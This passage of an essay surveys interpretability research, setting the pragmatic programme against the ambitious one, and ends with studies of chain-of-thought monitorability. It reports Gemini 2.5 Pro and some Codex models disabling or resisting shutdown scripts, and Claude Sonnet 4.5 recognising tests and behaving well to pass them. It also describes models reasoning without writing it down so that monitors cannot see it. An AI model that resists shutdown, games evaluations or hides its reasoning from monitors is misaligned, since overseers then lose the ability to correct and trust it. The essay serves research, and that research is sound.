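$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M(\text{without } S)}{M(\text{full model})}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M(S \text{ alone})}{M(\text{full model})}.$$

Sufficiency and necessity work well together on the network with two copies. Let $M$ be the output when the input is 1. The circuit with $A$ alone has a sufficiency of 1 but a necessity of 0, because $B$ still produces the same output after $A$ is removed. The circuit with both copies scores 1 on each measure. But adding an idle neuron to that circuit changes neither score, so the two measures can't detect unnecessary parts. Shi and colleagues' minimality test is designed to detect them.

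Tests of necessity and sufficiency are also limited because they depend only on which parts a researcher names. A correct account of what two neurons compute and a false account of the same neurons get identical scores. Swapping values between inputs could distinguish the two accounts, and so could asking people to predict the network's answers from each one. But Barez and colleagues acknowledge that studies with people are slow, expensive and subjective, and that the thresholds for success may have little theoretical basis.

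Their protocol is most useful against selective reporting. Researchers who follow it compare their method with simple baselines, such as random directions and single neurons, and publish all five results along with the failures. If a circuit scores well on faithfulness but changes with the random seed, they have to report both.

### Whether such rules come too early

All of these proposals depend on researchers knowing roughly what they are looking for, and in a young field they may not. If the field had settled its standards when researchers still took single neurons as the natural unit, a feature spread across many neurons might have counted as a failed explanation, and the superposition hypothesis would have been harder to reach. Today's proposals could lead to a similar mistake. The five dimensions, for instance, require the researcher to name a set of parts, and networks may turn out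 to have better units than those now available. Olah and Jermyn's case for qualitative work supports this worry.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its framework because exploration is meant to produce hypotheses. Lin and Liu reply that they don't impose any particular causal theory and ask only for the assumptions that an intervention already needs. These are fair answers, but many papers explore and make claims at the same time. The observation that a head responds oddly to repeated names can be tested later, but the statement that it copies the name to the output is a causal claim that other researchers will build on.

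The objection is stronger against fixed scores than against null models. A researcher who hasn't settled what a feature is can still repeat a search on random weights and see whether the same patterns appear. This requires no new training for methods applied to a finished model, and some comparisons need only a single run of the network. With 20 null models, the smallest possible $\hat p$ is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

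Waiting to check an exploratory tool is also risky, because people may start relying on it in the meantime. By the time Adebayo and colleagues checked guided backpropagation, other researchers had already built it into a system for finding shadows in ultrasound images.

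## Whether usefulness can stand in for understanding

Doctors can judge a system that maps shadows in ultrasound images by whether it finds them, without asking whether the maps explain how the network works. In late 2025 a leading interpretability team proposed judging much of its field similarly, by what its methods can do. Critics replied that a method nobody understands can stop working without warning, and that the field would be giving up its best chance of a deeper science.

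### Two programmes

Neel Nanda and the interpretability team at Google DeepMind set out *pragmatic interpretability* in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). In this approach, researchers pick a problem that matters for the safety of future AI, find a measurable task on today's models that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first. The team had previously hoped to reverse-engineer networks completely. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, had already reported Nanda's view that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead".

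*Ambitious interpretability* is the effort to fully understand how neural networks work. Leo Gao, whose team at OpenAI trained the weight-sparse transformers, defended it in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), speaking for himself rather than OpenAI.

### The pragmatic argument

Nanda's team calls the ultimate goal a North Star and the measurable stand-in a *proxy task*. Stopping future models from acting differently when tested is a North Star, but nobody can work on it directly because those models don't exist yet. A matching proxy task is to take a current model that acts differently when tested and suppress the difference. The team judges a proxy task by whether success at it would make a researcher more confident of progress towards the North Star.

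The case for working this way can be set out in steps:

1. The main aim is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, to turn out well. Research should pay off within about ten years.
2. Researchers easily convince themselves of progress they haven't made, so they need tests whose results don't depend on how convincing an explanation sounds.
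3. Near-complete reverse engineering still looks far off. Dictionaries of features leave an error that won't go away, networks compensate when someone disables a part, and models now work through long chains of reasoning and calls to other software.
4. Partial understanding has already been enough to do useful things.
5. Current models cheat, recognise tests and show other worrying behaviour that researchers could once only theorise about, so good proxy tasks now exist.
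6. One more researcher will therefore usually do more good by working on such tasks than by trying to reverse-engineer a network.

In its advice on what to research next, the team still wants some people to pursue ambitious work, and it can't rule out that they will succeed. It thinks that even researchers who only want to understand networks, and have no interest in safety, should check their insights against objective tasks. Its more controversial claim is that people should judge ambitious work, too, by its results on tasks and not by how small its approximation error is. This claim comes from the year the team spent improving sparse autoencoders by that kind of measure.

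Researchers following the programme may still explore out of curiosity, but only for a set period. The team tries to find out within two weeks whether a direction is working. If the period ends and the researcher has no task that confirms the insight, the team advises at most one extension, also with a deadline.

"Simple methods first" means prompting a model, reading its written reasoning, and training small classifiers on its activations before building anything new. The team took this approach to find out why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes prevented its own shutdown. The model was solving a series of maths problems, and its instructions warned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused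 it. When the team added that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied.

The team learned something about the model without having to look at any activations. The explanation "It is confused about priorities" correctly predicted what adding one sentence to the prompt would do. The explanation doesn't cover every model, though. Another group, Palisade, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models, which specialise in programming, occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt.

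### Steering a model that recognised its tests

The pragmatists' favourite example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to the DeepMind team, Anthropic ran its usual tests and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action to pass them.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic got round this by *steering*, which means adding a direction to a model's activations or subtracting one while it runs. To find the direction, they compared the activations for two prompts. Nanda (2025), in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, gives "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user" as the kind of pair they used. If $h_{\text{test}}$ and $h_{\text{real}}$ are the activations for the two prompts, then

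$$v = h_{\text{test}} - h_{\text{real}}, \qquad h' = h - \alpha v,$$

where $h$ is the model's activation during a test, $h'$ is what replaces it, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. With this vector subtracted, Sonnet 4.5 showed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time. Vectors from sparse autoencoders did no better, despite the years of work behind them. Nanda remarked that the field's pursuit of near-complete understanding had been basically useless here.

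Steering partly repaired a broken test of a leading model without requiring anyone to know how the model detects tests. But the meaning of the 8% depends on what the vector contains, and it contains everything that differs between the two prompts. Suppose one coordinate of the activations represents "this is a test" and another represents "be careful". If the test prompt gives (3, 2) and the other gives (1, 1), the vector is (2, 1). Subtracting it makes the model less likely to detect a test and also less careful, and a less careful model might misbehave more even if it still detected the test.

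Nanda's team raises a version of this worry: the vector might include concepts related to misalignment, in which case the steering caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. They don't think this happened, and a researcher could check by subtracting other vectors of the same size and seeing whether misbehaviour rises as much. The 8% is evidence of how Sonnet would treat real users only if the vector mostly represents awareness of being tested. That is a claim about what the model represents, so even this practical result depends on some interpretation being correct.

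### When a task tests understanding

Nanda's team warns that researchers can optimise a proxy too hard. A lie detector that only flags a model writing "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark full of such admissions and miss every strategic lie. The team advises researchers to keep asking how the proxy might differ from the goal, to test on different data, and to change the task when it stops tracking the goal. But someone has to notice the mismatch first. Barez and colleagues, who list pragmatic and ambitious interpretability among six research orientations, still count "the proxy fidelity problem" as open.

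The team also argues that proxy tasks need not be about control. A task can test whether investigators understand a model by having them find a goal that others have hidden in it. It can also be as simple as testing a prediction that might fail. For example, if a single direction in the activations controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model comply.

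Such a task tests understanding only to the extent that success requires it. The team admits that in the best-known auditing game, the investigators' dataset contained some obviously suspicious training documents, so some winning strategies amounted to a clever text search. Similarly, someone could find the refusal direction by trial and error. A successful experiment with it would support the claim that the direction matters, but not any particular account of how the model decides that a request is harmful.

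Lindsey, whose team did the Sonnet work, uses tasks differently. According to *A Pragmatic Vision*, his team starts with an interesting question or a strange behaviour and tries whatever comes to mind, including features, probes and steering, until they work out what is going on. Lindsey finds an objective task useful as a final check but not much help along the way, and he is wary of focusing on tasks too much. Nanda's team considers Lindsey's team unusually successful and thinks it has good reasons to follow its curiosity with fewer limits, but expects that few other teams do.

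The Sonnet example is good evidence that researchers should finish by testing their results objectively, but weaker evidence that they should use tasks to decide what to study, because the people who produced it don't usually choose their research that way.

### The case for full understanding

Gao gives two reasons to want more than useful results. One is that different explanations can fit the same behaviour. A model that behaves well may have good aims or may be scheming, and watching its behaviour might never settle which. He compares relying on behaviour to debugging a program by printing values, which gives a little evidence at a time and can build up a misleading picture. A programmer who switches to a debugger often discovers several wrong assumptions at once.

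Gao's other reason is that AGI will probably be very different from today's models, and someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of seeing when it will fail. He compares people who lack this understanding to people who repair software by changing settings until it runs, and then have no idea what will break it again. He thinks many pragmatic methods will certainly break eventually, and that their users are hoping they last long enough.

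Nanda's team would say that such a programme lacks feedback. Gao disagrees, and describes two kinds of test:

- **Feature quality.** A researcher describes when a feature is active, uses the description to predict its activations, and runs the model with the predicted values in place of the real ones. If the description is right, the model should perform as well as before.
- **Circuit faithfulness.** A researcher uses a strict test such as *causal scrubbing*, which swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap should make no difference. If performance drops, the explanation has missed something.

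According to Gao, every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest tests anyone has come up with. Researchers therefore have to use weaker tests, and progress means passing increasingly strict ones. Benchmarks usually stop being informative because models reach the top score. Gao's concern here is instead that a circuit that passes a strict test may look no more impressive than an older circuit that passed an easy one, so researchers have little reason to do the extra work unless the field values rigour more.

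If every explanation scores zero on a test, the test can't help researchers tell a nearly correct explanation from a hopeless one. Compact proofs had this weakness when applied to the coset account. Gao's plan therefore depends on its intermediate tests. If methods that do better on an easy test also tend to do better on the next one, researchers can work towards full understanding. Otherwise, an easy test is just another proxy that can mislead them.

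### Smaller circuits in specially trained models

Gao's main evidence of progress is his own team's work on sparse models. The attention heads in the 2022 circuit for indirect object identification have 1,664 channels, and the circuit doesn't cover the MLP blocks. Gao says his team can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Even the string-closing circuit, which has 12 nodes, is more than a hundred times smaller than the 2022 circuit.

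Gao's team also used a slightly stricter test. They replaced everything outside the circuit with averages over the full range of the model's training text, which carry less information about the task than Wang and colleagues' averages over sentences similar to the task.

The two circuits come from different kinds of model, though. GPT-2 Small was trained with no pressure to be readable, whereas Gao's team trained new, weight-sparse models. Their result shows that training can produce a network whose circuits people can follow, often after a day's work, but it doesn't explain how any existing model does the same job. Gao says this makes the comparison harder but not worthless, because he guesses the techniques can be extended. One idea is to connect a sparse model to an ordinary one on a narrow set of inputs and use the first to explain the second.

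Gao also says that averages are still a weaker test than full causal scrubbing, and that neurons chosen at random from a sparse model are much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits. He thinks that with better metrics, the field could produce a readable model on the scale of GPT-1, the first model in OpenAI's GPT series, and that what people learned from it would help them build a readable GPT-2. Nanda's team sees no sign that such techniques will become efficient enough for the most capable models. Gao replies that a method can be an important step even if it never reaches that scale.

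Both programmes therefore rely on measurement, and both admit that their measures will turn out to have flaws. They disagree about what to measure. The DeepMind team measures what somebody achieves with a method, and Gao measures how well an explanation accounts for the computation. The same piece of work can do well on one and badly on the other:

| Work | What it achieved | What it explained |
|---|---|---|
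| Steering Sonnet 4.5 | Exposed misaligned behaviour that the tests had missed | Very little about how the model recognises a test |
| Clarifying Gemini's prompt | Stopped the model from disabling the shutdown | Why the model behaved oddly, but not how it weighed its instructions |
| The circuit for closing strings | Nothing of direct use for safety | The main steps of the computation, in a small model trained to be readable |

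Nanda's team accepts this and has widened its scope accordingly. It used to study the internals of models to understand them. It now also includes work that uses internals for other purposes, such as steering, and work that seeks understanding by other means, such as reading a model's written reasoning.

### Whether anyone could understand a whole model

A commenter on Gao's post asked him what full understanding would be. If it means that one person can answer any question about a model, the commenter thinks it is impossible, because models absorb more detail about the world than a human mind could hold. A person could instead look up the relevant part of the model for each question. But to be certain of an answer, they would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it, which means accounting for all the detail. The remaining option is to accept good arguments that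 fall short of proof. The commenter used to be more hopeful about those, but networks that repair themselves and attention heads that work against the right answer make them hard to construct. If the programme accepts such arguments, the commenter says, it isn't clear why it should be called ambitious instead of pragmatic.

Gao concedes in the post that full understanding may not be possible, but defends pursuing it as a big gamble that would be very valuable if it succeeded. The commenter likes most of the actual projects and expects many of them to carry over to future systems better than pragmatic work would. So the two may mostly agree about what researchers should do next.

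The commenter's second step is strongest against claims that something is absent. One good experiment can show that subtracting a vector changes a behaviour, but to show that a model contains no deceptive reasoning, a researcher has to account for every part of it. Nanda described that second kind of assurance as one of the narrow hopes that had held interpretability back. Pragmatic methods may catch many cases of deception, but nobody can use them to certify that none remain. Developers who want that certification would need something closer to what Gao is pursuing.

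Another commenter argued, for a different reason, that pragmatic methods can ultimately achieve less than ambitious ones. If developers keep changing a model until a detector for bad intentions stops flagging it, they may end up with a model that hides its intentions from the detector. With a deeper understanding, they could find out why the model had gone wrong and correct the cause. The commenter admitted that promising ambitious projects might need ten years, perhaps with a lot of help from AI, and might look very limited until then.

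### Curiosity and breakthroughs

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected to the style of reasoning behind the pivot in a comment on the DeepMind post. He wrote that planning around impact, comparative advantage and results in ten years steers people away from important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them. Ngo had made much the same argument in 2023 in reply to Charbel-Raphaël's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), which criticised interpretability researchers' reasons for expecting their work to be useful. He wrote then that big breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand.

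Nanda's team anticipated the objection and grants that it may be right. Its members disagree about how much undirected work the field needs, but they expect such work to attract a disproportionate share of researchers anyway, because many of them enjoy it. They also point out that persistence helps only when the idea is good, and that researchers find it hard to tell which of their ideas are good.

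Newton and Darwin are a biased sample, since few people remember those who followed their curiosity for decades and found nothing. But several of the best findings about small networks, such as the pizza algorithm, would have been hard to plan, and a researcher who dropped every line of work that didn't produce a useful task might have missed them.

In his comments, Ngo also distinguished engineering approaches, which try to make models somewhat safer, from scientific ones, which might reveal something fundamental about intelligence and whose success people could recognise in advance. He wanted more scientific work and worried that pragmatic interpretability was moving towards engineering. Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, replied that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from what Ngo calls engineering, a category so broad that it includes much of what academics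 call science. Shah expects such work to reduce the risk from AI substantially, whereas Ngo isn't sure that most of it helps at all. They disagree about AI safety as a whole, and evidence about interpretability methods is unlikely to resolve that.

Another commenter asked whether curiosity was so safe a guide, since it had also driven much of the AI progress that now worries people. Ngo replied that early AI researchers had been trying to understand cognition, and that deep learning could be seen as setting that goal aside to improve scores that were easier to read. He admitted that it is easy to fit history to such a theory afterwards.

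### Giving up on mechanisms

Hendrycks and Hiscott had gone further than Nanda's team seven months earlier, in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue by analogy with other complex systems, noting that meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule and that few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. They also argue that a leading model is too large to explain briefly. Its weights fill terabytes, while a person can hold only about a paragraph of explanation in short-term memory. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, a far smaller model could presumably do it too. Any short account must therefore leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

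Hendrycks and Hiscott support this with a list of techniques that raised hopes and then disappointed. Researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT, but the pattern vanished on a different dataset. A DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-weight model that handle one task, and those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the field should put fewer resources into mechanistic interpretability and plan on the assumption that it will fail. They would start from patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering that they have helped to develop.

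The argument about size is strong against a short explanation of a whole model, but much weaker against a long one. Teams of engineers understand operating systems well enough to repair them, even though no one person can keep track of a whole system. The argument also doesn't rule out short explanations of single behaviours, as long as researchers say which cases they cover. Top-down methods require interpretation too. Steering Sonnet 4.5 with a direction in its activations is the kind of method Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, and someone still has to show what the direction represents.

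In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts (2025) answers several arguments of this type. He argues that neural networks ought to be easier to understand than living things, which biologists still try to understand, because neural networks are closed systems that people designed and built. He also lists cases where looking inside a network led to a better one. In 2013, for example, two researchers used a new way of visualising an image classifier to design one that outperformed its rivals on ImageNet.

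Potts finds the criticism about safety the hardest to answer. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering, people noticed from its behaviour, traced the causes informally and fixed the problem through training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used circuit analysis. Potts wrote in August 2025 that he still had no success story. If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely on a massive amount of adversarial testing for now and invest in interpretability for when such tests begin to fail.

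An early example of such a failure appeared in Sonnet 4.5 soon afterwards, and work on the model's internals helped. That supports Potts's case for long-term investment and counts against Hendrycks and Hiscott's claim that the returns have been roughly nonexistent. It doesn't show that researchers need circuits or algorithms, because the steering in that work used neither.

### Two scoreboards

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog essay, objects that the pragmatic programme mixes two aims. It accepts that work can be judged by how much it teaches people about a model or by how far it moves a chosen metric, but argues that when researchers try to do both, the metric comes to dominate. Methods that use a model's internals take more effort and add complexity, and they then have to outperform simply changing the prompt. The projects that survive are the ones that do, whether or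 not anyone learned anything from them. The essay advises researchers to commit to one aim or the other.

In one method, a language model describes another model's activations in words. The method's developers warn that it can't show which part of an activation led to a description, and that the describing model might add its own inferences and report structure that isn't there. Someone using the method to check whether a model suspects it is being tested could therefore be reading the describing model's guess.

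The advice to choose one side goes too far, though the worry about incentives is reasonable and the benchmark literature has plenty of cases like it. A prediction that could have failed, such as the one about Gemini's prompt, is both a metric and a test of understanding. The collapse the essay describes happens when people stop asking why a method won. A team can guard against it by stating beforehand what its explanation and a simpler rival would each predict, then reporting both.

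The two programmes may also keep arguing about methods because the field never agreed on an end goal. One candidate is *debuggability*, which means tracing a failure to a particular mechanism, changing that mechanism without breaking anything else, and proving that the failure can't recur on a clearly defined set of inputs. This goal allows several descriptions of the same model, provided that each is exact within its stated limits, so it doesn't require a single true algorithm. It keeps Gao's rigour and the DeepMind team's interest in results. The proofs are the hard part, as the weak guarantees for very small transformers showed.

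### When models stop writing down their reasoning

By 2026 the field was beginning to feel exciting again, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, which describes researchers who had given up hope of "One True Technique" and started over. During the same year, one of the simplest pragmatic methods became less reliable.

That method is to read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (2026) reported that leading models had little control over what they wrote, which made it harder for them to hide anything. But in November, Jeffrey Wang, Jakub Pachocki and others at OpenAI reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that models that are better at predicting text can also do more reasoning without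 writing it down, and that reinforcement learning can give models more control over what they write. They call their measures of these two abilities imperfect proxies, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar trend when it tested models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. The report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

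A Chinese news article on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems earlier models had solved this way would take such a student about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving out particular content when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use, and it still considers monitoring useful.

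These findings support Gao's prediction that convenient methods will stop working. They don't refute the pragmatic programme, in which researchers move on to more complicated methods once the simple ones fail. In the shutdown investigation, the team got its hypothesis from Gemini's written reasoning. With a model that doesn't write out its reasoning, they would have had to find the hypothesis some other way, but they could still have tested it by changing the prompt and predicting the result.

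Steering and probes don't need written reasoning, so they are likely to become more important, but they will also be harder to check. When a model writes "this looks like a test", a researcher can compare the remark with what a steering vector seems to do. If the model writes nothing and behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test, its words and behaviour provide much less evidence about what the vector represents, and the researcher has to rely more on an account of the computation itself.
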